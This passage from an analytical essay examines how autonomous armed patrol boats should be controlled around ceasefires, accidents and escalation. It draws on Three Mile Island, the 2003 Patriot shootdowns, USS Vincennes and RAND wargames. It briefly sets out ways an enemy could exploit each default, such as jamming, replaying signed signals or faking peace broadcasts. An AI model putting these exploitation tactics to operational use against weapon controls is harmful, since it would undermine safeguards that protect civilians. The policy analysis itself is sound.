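But a unit that has not heard about a ceasefire has no reason to pause and start again. Between the two bursts of fire, Iranian state television reported an attack on an oil refinery on Lavan Island, and the second burst may have been retaliation. Different units may also have fired the two bursts. The Guards' account fits neither explanation, because they denied on 10 April that Iran had launched anything at any country since the ceasefire began (Bernama, *Iran Denies Launching Missiles At Gulf States After Ceasefire*, 2026).

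Whatever caused that day's attacks, they did not continue for weeks. The United Arab Emirates reported the next Iranian attack on its territory on 4 May, according to WDEF's *UAE says Iran launched 4 cruise missiles*, and Israel reported no Iranian missiles until 7 June. Either someone reached the launch crews, or the crews heard the news some other way and complied. A dispersed human force can evidently stop, though perhaps not at the exact time its leaders promised.

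Later breaches are weaker evidence about pre-delegation, because Iran's leaders seem to have wanted them. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, April 18, 2026* (2026) judged that the Guards attacked ships that day partly to gain leverage. The two countries signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but in late November they were still exchanging strikes and Iran was still claiming attacks on shipping, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran's leaders would be unlikely to claim these attacks publicly if they were struggling to stop them.

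Some of the damage reported in November came from weapons that no leader could have called off. The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* reports that the Guards said at least 12 vessels had struck mines in the Strait of Hormuz in one week, although the British shipping monitor blamed "unidentified projectiles" for damage to a number of ships. Whoever lays a simple contact mine authorises its detonation in advance and cannot cancel it by radio. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 addressed this danger by requiring unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their layer's control.

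### What a machine would do differently

An isolated crew may fire to avenge its commander or because it believes a rumour that the enemy has broken the truce. Boat 4 does not seek revenge, and if it accepts only messages with a valid digital signature, a rumour cannot make it resume fighting, while a genuine order to stop takes effect as soon as it arrives. If only the admiral's headquarters holds the signing key, no rival leader can give the boat valid orders.

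The crew also have the advantage that they can notice the war has changed, because the bombing stops, they hear the news on the radio, or a cousin phones from the capital. Boat 4 may detect that tankers are moving again with their lights on and that nobody has attacked since 0400, but it will keep applying its firing rules unless its designers prepared it to treat those things as signs of a ceasefire.

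A more capable program could monitor news broadcasts and draw the obvious conclusion, but the news may repeat a rumour, and an enemy can fake a broadcast. The designers can reduce the danger by letting unsigned news make the boat more cautious but never less. An enemy could still disarm the boat with false news of peace.

People, too, can fail to recognise that a war has ended. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, kept fighting on a Philippine island until 1974, almost 29 years after Japan surrendered. He dismissed leaflets about the surrender as an enemy trick. In effect he demanded an authenticated order, and he gave up only when his former commander came to relieve him in person.

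Human commanders also vary in how they act when cut off from headquarters. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that he expected disciplined Iranian units to keep fighting and less experienced ones to fall into confusion. By contrast, ten boats programmed with the same default and given the same last message would either all keep firing or all stop.

An admiral would also find it harder to say that a boat's attack "was not our choice". Somebody at headquarters approved the setting that determines what the boat does when it hears nothing from them, and an inquiry could find that setting.

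### A ceasefire at 0400

Suppose the boats' orders let them fire at attackers until 0600. At 0345 someone jams the link. At 0350 diplomats agree on a ceasefire from 0400, but the admiral cannot tell the boats. A default that the admiral chose the previous evening determines how long they remain a danger to the truce.

| Default | Boats lose permission to fire | Overlap with the ceasefire | How an enemy could exploit it |
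|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on until the order ends | 0600 | 2 hours | Keep jamming, send a vessel close enough to draw fire, and accuse the admiral of breaking the truce |
| Carry on until an earlier fixed expiry time | 0430 | 30 minutes | Learn the time, jam the new order, and attack at 0431 |
| Carry on for 30 minutes after the last renewal signal, sent every 10 minutes | 0410 | 10 minutes | Jam for half an hour, then attack |
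| Hold fire as soon as the link fails | 0345 | None | Jam briefly before any attack |

Either the other government or a militia that wants the war to continue could jam the link. The militia would welcome two hours of firing after the ceasefire.

The early expiry time is the easiest to build, since it needs only a clock. But many clocks take the time from satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can fake, so each boat should carry a clock that works without them. The admiral must also issue fresh permission before every expiry, and an enemy who watches for a few nights may work out when the boats stop firing.

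With renewal signals, it is harder to predict when permission will end, because it ends 30 minutes after the last signal that got through. The system also has to tolerate ordinary interference. If each signal independently has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, a boat that loses permission after one missed signal would almost certainly lose it at some point in an eight-hour night, because all 48 signals would have to arrive. If it takes three missed signals in a row, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The drawback is that the boat may fire for up to half an hour without hearing from anyone. Each signal should also include the time and a digital signature, or an enemy could record a genuine one at 0330 and replay it at 0500 to keep the boats shooting.

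Holding fire as soon as contact with headquarters is lost is the safest default for preserving the ceasefire, but it leaves the tankers most exposed. An attacker needs 145 seconds to close in from 3,000 metres, so a cheap jammer that works for three minutes would block contact for the whole approach.

The admiral can set different defaults for different kinds of shot. When the boats lose the link, they could immediately stop chasing vessels and stop firing at anything that is retreating or has people aboard. They could keep permission until 0600 to stop an uncrewed explosive craft on its final run at a tanker. Most ceasefires leave each side free to defend itself, so that shot would be easy to justify at 0415, whereas a four-mile chase would look like a breach. An enemy who understood the arrangement would put a person in the explosive skiff. The boats could still sound their horns and steer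 between the skiff and the tanker, but they might lose the tanker, and the admiral should accept that risk knowingly before they sail.

A slow second link would also help. The order to stop is short enough to send over a very slow signal, which engineers can make much harder to jam than a fast one. At one bit per second, a 512-bit digital signature would take about nine minutes to send, which is too slow for approving shots but fast enough for an order to stop fighting. After half an hour of silence, the boats could also withdraw to a meeting point where the patrol ship could signal to them by lamp.

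Renewal signals also let headquarters end the firing simply by no longer sending them. If the admiral stops when the diplomats agree at 0350, every boat will lose its permission to fire by 0420, and jamming cannot prevent this. The diplomats could then set the ceasefire for 0420 instead of 0400. Under the original order, the earliest ceasefire the admiral could guarantee is 0600.

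## Accidents under central and local machine control

A reliable stop order protects a ceasefire, but it comes too late for a fishing crew that boat 4 has already mistaken for attackers and fired on. This can happen even when the link works, the orders are current and nobody means any harm. Armed forces have killed their own pilots and foreign airline passengers in this way. It is not obvious whether the admiral could make such mistakes rarer by moving decisions ashore or out to the boats. The best-known argument on the question was first made about a power station.

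### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow built his theory of "normal accidents" on the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor's core melted. According to the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, all of it could have melted if someone had not arrived about two hours later with a fresh view of the problem.

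Perrow blamed the plant's interactive complexity and tight coupling more than its staff. Interactive complexity means small failures can combine in ways no designer foresaw. Tight coupling means one event triggers the next too fast for anyone to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because everyone understands what happens when it breaks. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both properties, and so do some weapon systems.

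Tight coupling favours central control, because events follow quickly in a fixed order and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. Complexity favours local control, because only the people beside the equipment can make sense of several small faults that interact. A system with both properties needs both kinds of control at once, which *Accidents, Normal* calls "difficult, and perhaps impossible". The risky systems that Perrow studied tended to be too centralised, since designers and managers like to keep power, although quick central responses had advantages. He saw no clear solution except to redesign such systems and accept lower efficiency, or to abandon the most dangerous ones.

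The boats can easily have both properties. Suppose an update to the list of expected vessels accidentally deletes the unlit boat that the fishing cooperative telephoned about. Salt has clouded boat 3's camera, so the boats pass its contacts to boat 4, which happens to see the unlit boat from an angle that hides the nets. No single fault here would get the unlit boat sunk, but the combination might. Boat 4 decides in 2 seconds, so a person who arrived two hours later to take a fresh look would be too late.

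Software also weakens Perrow's case for local decisions. He wanted people at the scene to decide because they might understand something the designers had missed. Moving a program from the shore to boat 4 brings the decision closer to the fishing vessel, but it adds that understanding only if the program can recognise a situation its makers never prepared it for. Otherwise the boats would respond as fast and as uniformly as a central system, but without being able to see the whole strait.

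The admiral can sometimes loosen the coupling instead of moving the decision. Air traffic control became safer this way when separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft further apart. In the strait, the admiral could set aside a lane for fishing boats and require approval before any armed boat fires into it. This would keep many mistakes from causing deaths. Attackers would soon learn to use the lane, so the admiral would have to put a patrol ship there or accept more danger to the tankers.

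### The reply from aircraft carriers

In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to have fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes their best-known example, the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier, where young sailors move jets, fuel and bombs around a small space while other jets land. In quiet periods the crew follow the ordinary chain of command, but when the pace rises, authority passes to whoever is nearest the problem and knows most about it, regardless of rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck may stop a landing, and must do so if they see a danger.

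If this is right, an organisation can be centralised at some times and decentralised at others, which is close to what Perrow doubted was possible. The researchers, whose approach became known as high-reliability theory, attribute reliability to intensive training, learning from experience and a concern for safety at every level. Carrier crews get a lot of practice because they launch and land aircraft day after day, whereas the ten boats might patrol for months without firing at anything.

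The sailor's right is also a right to stop, and a pilot who cannot land can usually circle and try again. The admiral could copy the rule by letting any one boat make all ten hold fire. If each boat independently had a 1 per cent chance of calling a false halt during an attack, the chance that at least one would do so while a tanker needed protection would be 9.6 per cent. An enemy who learned what made a boat call a halt could trigger one at will. The rule would still be useful for doubtful vessels far from any tanker, since waiting does little harm there.

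The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the record of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases too. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so pilots heard the signal to take off. They ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing war had begun. Staff rang Duluth and learned of the mistake, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop the aircraft.

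The people on the spot deserve some credit for that ending, and this is consistent with the carrier research. But the alarm, which was a safety device, linked the bases and so let one guard's error affect pilots in another state. Sagan concluded that extra safeguards can do more harm than good. He also found that military organisations often failed to learn from accidents because their members had reputations and budgets to protect. He judged high-reliability theory the weaker of the two theories.

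Its defenders can answer that no accidental nuclear war ever happened, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than it sounds. If the risk had been 2 per cent a year, there would have been a 40 per cent chance of getting through 45 years without one. Near misses are more informative because there are more of them.

### One fault or ten

Suppose each of the ten boats meets one fishing vessel during the night, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for an attacker. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. The chance that all ten boats make this mistake is 0.01¹⁰, which is negligible.

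Suppose instead that something all ten boats depend on has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes every boat misidentify its vessel. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault makes many units fail in the same way at the same time. The chance of at least one mistake and the chance of ten mistakes are now both 1 per cent.

| Fishing vessels misidentified | Independent errors | One fault shared by all ten boats |
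|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 99% |
| One | 9.1% | 0% |
| Two to nine | 0.4% | 0% |
| Ten | Almost 0% | 1% |
| Average number | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the boats sank every vessel they misidentified, they would sink about 100 in 1,000 such nights in either case. With independent errors, the sinkings would be spread over about 96 nights, nearly always one at a time. With a shared fault, they would fall on about 10 nights, with ten sinkings each. Most governments would find it far harder to explain the sinking of ten fishing vessels in one night than the sinking of one.

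The calculation does not depend on where the machine is. A program ashore that has learned to treat a new kind of fishing net as a rocket launcher will misidentify all ten vessels if they all carry the net. Ten boats that each run a copy of the program will make the same mistake, even if they never communicate. Using ten computers instead of one protects the force if a computer breaks, but not if all ten contain the same bad rule.

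A single central program does not always produce shared errors. If spray on one lens makes it misread one vessel, it may still identify the other nine correctly, and its errors will be close to independent. The admiral therefore needs to ask what could make several boats fail together, such as a faulty model, a bad update, a false satellite-navigation signal or fog over the whole strait. Ten human lieutenants can also share an error if they have all read the same mistaken intelligence warning.

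In most real systems, errors are neither fully independent nor fully shared. Suppose each of ten boats has a 1 per cent risk of making a mistake on a given night, with a tenth of that risk coming from a fault they all share and the rest from independent causes. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 8.7 per cent, close to the figure for fully independent errors. But the chance that all ten boats make a mistake is 0.1 per cent, or one night in 1,000, whereas it would be practically zero if the errors were independent. Almost all the risk of such a disaster comes from the shared fault, which testers will not find by examining one boat at a time.

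Time to react can reverse the comparison. If the boats meet their fishing vessels an hour apart, and headquarters halts all ten as soon as one sinks a vessel by mistake, then a shared fault leads to one sinking on 1 per cent of nights, and independent errors lead to one on 9.6 per cent. The shared fault then does much less harm, because the first mistake reveals it and one order stops the rest. The shared fault is more dangerous when the boats fire within seconds of one another, or when jamming prevents the order to halt from reaching them.

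Using two different models reduces some risks but increases others. If five boats run one model and five run another, and the models' faults are unrelated, the chance of ten mistakes falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The chance of at least one mistake nearly doubles, to 1.99 per cent, and the average number of mistakes stays at 0.1. If every boat instead runs both models and fires only when both identify an attacker, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.01 per cent. But if each model misses 5 per cent of real attackers, the pair will miss up to 9.75 per cent. Two models trained on the same photographs may also well make the same mistakes.

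### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is a ground-based system of radars and missiles for defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a human approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless a human vetoes. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer telling him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly.

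The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted up to 62 American and allied Patriot units in the campaign. These units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were guarding, and probably stopped every one. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights through the same skies. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the American batteries' 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. That is 18 per cent of the engagements, but only about one shootdown for every 20,500 flights.

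Both figures are correct, and similar ones could easily arise in the strait. Suppose 1,000 fishing vessels and 10 attackers pass through in a month, and the boats recognise every attacker but mistake 1 per cent of the fishing vessels for attackers. They will fire at 20 vessels, 10 of them fishing vessels. The software's maker could truthfully advertise it as 99 per cent accurate on fishing vessels, even though half the vessels it targeted would be targeted by mistake.

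On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several faults that together contributed to the accident. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery could have checked a second, simpler set of codes, but nobody had loaded them. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to fit a descending jet because it covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was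 likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

The criteria for what counts as a missile were set long before the war. Software at the battery applied them to this aircraft. The crew there decided to fire, but they relied on criteria that others had written and lacked most of the air picture. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American finding that the crew acted within their procedures and rules of engagement.

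A better link would probably have helped. The British board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have improved the crew's chances of recognising the Tornado as friendly. This supports sharing information with the battery, but not necessarily taking the decision away from it, because a crew facing a real missile might not survive a slow exchange over a relay. Waiting would probably have worked too, since the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Leaving the whole decision to the machine would not have helped, because the Tornado met all of the machine's criteria.

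Narrower criteria would have been safer for the Tornado under any command structure. But if Iraq had secretly bought an unfamiliar missile, every battery using the narrower criteria might have failed to recognise it.

After this accident, commanders added a central check. Batteries could stay in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until someone had reviewed the target again. That arrangement failed on 2 April, when a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

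The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official findings. One battery mistook White's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the others more confident, because the operators treated the reports as independent. Three observers who each raise a false alarm on one track in 100 would all be wrong together on one track in a million if their errors were independent, but on one in 100 if the same misleading signal fooled them all.

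Accounts of the last step differ. According to the summary, the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley, who led the Army's later study of the human errors, writes that the officer in charge there said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and once a launcher was ready it fired. He adds that radar interference had produced a false missile track, and that the interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for that target. Hawley's version explains more, but he published it 14 years after the event.

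In both versions of events, people at the command centre had the authority to release the missiles, so more central control had not prevented a second shootdown. If Hawley is right, semi-automatic mode at the batteries would have helped, because "get ready" and "fire" would have been separate steps. If the centre did order the launch, a local operator could have prevented it only by doubting three reports that agreed. A check against a source outside Patriot, such as the Navy's record of where its aircraft were, might have helped in either case.

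The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from the war, since a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can obtain permission. No ballistic missile that Patriot could have engaged came after that, so the new rule was never tested. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions, while acknowledging that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic design. Its advice is sound for a war with 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, but much less so when dozens of missiles arrive in one night.

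Perrow's theory fits these accidents only in part. In an essay for The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe and failures still combine unexpectedly. The Tornado's silent transponder and the battery's missing codes look like such a combination. But operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley writes that developers had not fully fixed the problem, and that crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system without being warned about it. An Army board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". People could have corrected both the misclassification and the training before the war.

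The Patriot record also matters to the calculation about shared faults, because the batteries had a common weakness but did not all fire at friendly aircraft on the same night. In the Tornado's case, the weakness did harm only when a transponder that wasn't working and an unlucky flight path coincided at one battery. Copies of the same software will fail together only if something triggers their common weakness in all of them at once, as fog or a new kind of net could in the strait.

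### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system, one of the most advanced of its time, tracked the airliner correctly from take-off. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony and found that crew members had misread or misreported what the system showed.

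The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. An operator checked the airliner's transponder, but for almost 90 seconds he left his equipment set to receive replies from the area of the airport while the aircraft flew away. He then saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, as Aegis recorded only a civilian-type code for the airliner. But the operator announced a possible F-14, and the label spread through the control room.

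In the last minute, another sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was actually climbing through about 12,000 feet. The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, did not display altitude, so he relied on his air-defence adviser. The adviser could have checked a small readout on his own console but repeated the report without doing so. Medical specialists suggested that the sailor, already convinced that he was tracking a fighter, had unconsciously made the data fit that belief. Rogers fired about 3 minutes 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat.

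Sailors at their consoles therefore decided what the aircraft was, and Rogers decided to fire. He had asked for approval from his superior, an admiral aboard another ship, who agreed and told him to warn the aircraft first. But the admiral had no live data link, so he could not check the identification, and his approval relied on the same mistaken report. With a link, his staff might have noticed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian-type code.

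Senior officers disagreed about whether the misreadings caused the shootdown. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought that the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this, pointing out that the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield, during a battle, without answering repeated warnings.

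Their disagreement matters for anyone who concludes that a machine should have decided. The result would have depended on the rule that someone had written beforehand. Aegis had accurate measurements, but it could not identify types of aircraft, and the airliner was already labelled "unknown, assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast. A program told to protect the ship from any assumed enemy that closed to 20 miles and ignored warnings would have fired on correct data. It might have fired earlier than Rogers did, because he had announced that he would fire at 20 miles and then waited. A program that gave enough weight to the steady climb and the civilian-type code would have held fire.

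The American military was also investigating itself in the inquiry, and *Accidents, Normal* warns that such investigations are rarely impartial. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters, although its crew had claimed otherwise in radio warnings to the airliner. The findings about altitude and transponder codes are more reliable because they rest on recorded data that embarrassed the crew.

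Some people at the scene did doubt that the aircraft was a threat. An officer on the Vincennes told Rogers that it might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims. They remembered reporting this, but the officer they said they had told did not recall hearing it. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his own ship, and turned his attention elsewhere. None of these doubts stopped the Vincennes, which had tactical control of the Sides, from launching its missiles.

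A rule like the one on the carrier deck might have saved the airliner if it had let anyone who believed the plane was civilian demand another check of its altitude. The ten boats could easily follow such a rule. Before boat 4 fires at a vessel it is unsure about, boat 5 could examine the vessel from the other side and report what it finds. If both boats run the same model, boat 5's agreement adds little, because the same fault may have misled them both. If boat 5 disagrees, boat 4 has a good reason to wait.

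## Escalation between two forces that have delegated

A second check by boat 5 can catch a mistake by boat 4, but a fight can also escalate without any boat making a mistake. Suppose the country across the strait also patrols with armed uncrewed boats, and both governments want to answer any attack firmly enough to deter another. Even if every boat identifies its attacker correctly and fires back as its designers intended, the two countries could be at war by morning without either government wanting it. More accurate software does not remove this kind of inadvertent escalation, because these exchanges result from deliberate acts.

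### Replies that feed on each other

In a simple model, each side's units answer an attack with a fixed multiple of the force used against them. The admiral's multiple is a and the enemy's is b. If the enemy fires 10 rounds, the admiral's boats fire 10a rounds back, and the enemy answers with 10ab. Each pair of replies multiplies the force by ab, so the exchange grows if ab is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less.

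| Admiral's multiple | Enemy's multiple | Product | Force after ten replies, compared with the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 6.2 times |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 times |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 2.6 times |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.8 times |

With both multiples at 1.2 and five seconds per reply, an attack of 10 rounds grows to 62 after ten replies, or 50 seconds. The watch officer, who needs 20 seconds to get an order to the boats, could intervene after four replies, when the number of rounds has roughly doubled. If the admiral needs five minutes to wake up and hear what has happened, the formula gives more than half a million rounds by then, so in practice the boats would have run out of ammunition long before.

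The second row of the table shows that restraint on one side may not be enough. The third row could describe two governments that both want to match the last attack exactly but overestimate its size by 10 per cent, perhaps because their boats count warning shots as part of the attack.

The time between replies does not affect whether the exchange grows. If each reply took an hour, the force used would still grow sixfold, but leaders would have ten hours to notice and change the rule. Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races, which describe governments reacting over years, have a similar condition for runaway growth.

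The model leaves out much of what matters in a real fight. A strong reply may frighten the enemy into stopping, which is what both governments hoped for. A side may answer with a different kind of attack, such as jamming a port's radar, which is hard to measure in rounds. The multiples may also change during the fight, especially when somebody dies.

The admiral can choose only one of the two multiples. If the enemy answers each attack with 1.2 times its strength, the exchange shrinks as long as the admiral's multiple is below 0.83. But an enemy commander who discovered this rule could attack knowing that the reply would always be weaker.

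### The flash crash and its circuit breakers

Something similar happened in American financial markets on 6 May 2010. According to the market regulators' joint inquiry, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, about 9 per cent, but it recovered most of the sudden fall within minutes.

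This could happen without any program malfunctioning, but deceit may have contributed. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. An enemy who understood the boats' reply rule could provoke them in the same way.

An automatic five-second pause in the futures market helped to end the fall, because buyers returned when trading resumed. Some individual shares kept falling for several minutes because the pause did not cover them. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced circuit breakers that automatically halt trading in an individual share after its price moves sharply.

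A financial exchange can halt trading because every order passes through it, but two navies have no equivalent body that could stop them firing. They would have to agree on what triggers a pause, and they may not even agree on who fired first. Stopping would hurt the side that is winning, and the other side could use the pause to reload. Either side could also attack and then trigger the pause before the other could respond. Traders accept a halt partly because they expect to do business the next day and partly because an exchange can cancel a bad trade, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be reversed.

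Rivals might still agree on something weaker. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, co-author of the automation-bias experiment, suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about the machine-learning military systems they deploy. The forum could help them explain an incident afterwards, but it could not interrupt a 50-second exchange. Breaking Defense reports that a wargame run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution led to a related proposal, for Washington to take the lead on rules that keep American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles from colliding.

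The admiral can also install a circuit breaker without anyone's agreement. For example, the boats' permission to retaliate could lapse after 30 seconds of fighting unless a person renewed it. Six replies fit into that time, so with both multiples at 1.2 the level of force would roughly triple before the admiral's boats stopped. In the model, the enemy then has nothing left to respond to. A real enemy might keep attacking, so the boats would still need permission to stop a craft on its final run at a tanker. The enemy's software might treat even those defensive shots as a new attack.

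### RAND's 2020 wargame

RAND published the best-known wargame on this problem in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The lead author, Yuna Wong, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the question was whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions at that speed. In the scenario, China was the dominant regional power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems.

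A December 2020 article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives the moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI decision-support system. This had little effect because Chinese carriers had not modernised much.
2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan and China both claim, and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched.
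3. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine warfare and used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was lost.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. They then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.
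6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew beyond missile range, and China declared victory.

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

Before the game, Wong and her colleagues had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. But she said the first deaths "really raised the temperature", and that it was a different game afterwards. In the reply model, the multiples rose when people died. The earlier attacks on uncrewed craft had seemed to have few consequences, but they brought submarine hunters into the area, and the hunters then killed a crew.

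RAND distinguished between who makes the decisions and who is physically present. The United States and Japan mostly had people making the decisions and machines in the area. RAND judged this the safer combination, because people can intervene and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. China left many decisions to machines but still had people aboard its ships and submarines, so a machine's miscalculation could kill people. But according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, the American and Japanese approach left China with the initiative.

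Taking the sailors off the admiral's ten boats removes only some of the people from the strait, because crewed tankers and fishing vessels pass through all night. An enemy may also think it can safely sink an uncrewed boat as a warning, while the admiral's government treats the sinking as an attack on the nation.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The published sequence of moves better supports two other causes, the puzzling blockade and the willingness to attack uncrewed craft, both of which could operate at human speed. The side that kept people in charge also caused the first deaths. The game shows that escalation can happen in this way. RAND called the study exploratory, and one game cannot show how likely such escalation is or whether the same players would have behaved differently without the machines.

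### Guessing who meant it

When China's destroyer appeared off a single port, the Americans had to guess whether Chinese leaders meant it as a limited warning or software had generated a plan that no officer would have chosen. RAND argues that deterrence used to involve people trying to understand other people, and now also requires people and machines to interpret one another.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could change the admiral's judgement. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that enemy leaders have decided to attack tonight. If they have, a shot at boat 4 is 90 per cent likely. If they have not, a crewed enemy patrol has a 1 per cent chance of firing anyway, and a patrol run by software has a 5 per cent chance. A shot from the crewed patrol therefore raises the probability that leaders have decided to attack to 91 per cent, while a shot from the software-run patrol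 raises it to only 67 per cent.

The admiral therefore has more reason to wait and ask questions when a machine fires than when a crew does. This could prevent a war, but it also makes deliberate warnings less effective. If enemy leaders fire one burst to mean "come no closer", the admiral may take it for a fault, and the leaders may then fire something larger. Leaders who ordered an attack can also blame the software. Iran's foreign minister made a comparable claim about cut-off human units after the strike on Oman.

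Players in RAND's game tried to send signals by changing how much autonomy their machines had. A fully automatic defence can serve as a threat because nobody will hesitate before it fires. But an enemy cannot see a software setting, and a boat that needs approval to fire looks the same as one that does not. A commander would have to announce the setting, and the enemy would have to believe it. RAND also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, though it adds that allies may not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment.

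Signals of restraint may be even harder to interpret, and RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding them. If the admiral pulls five boats back to show restraint, a program trained to find gaps in a patrol line may treat the withdrawal as an opportunity.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment on a related question, whether people escalate more when they don't know how far a rival relies on AI. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' national security experience played through a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. Some received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and the others did not. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, although the players without the estimate tried harder to reach the rival through diplomacy.

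CSIS concluded that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but this experiment cannot support so strong a claim. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of one yes-or-no choice would have reliably detected only a very large difference, such as 25 per cent in one group and 75 per cent in the other. The rival's moves also followed a script, and people made every decision on the players' side, so two delegated forces never reacted to each other. But CSIS is right that warnings about "flash wars" had rested mostly on scenarios and illustrative games.

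### Wargames between language models

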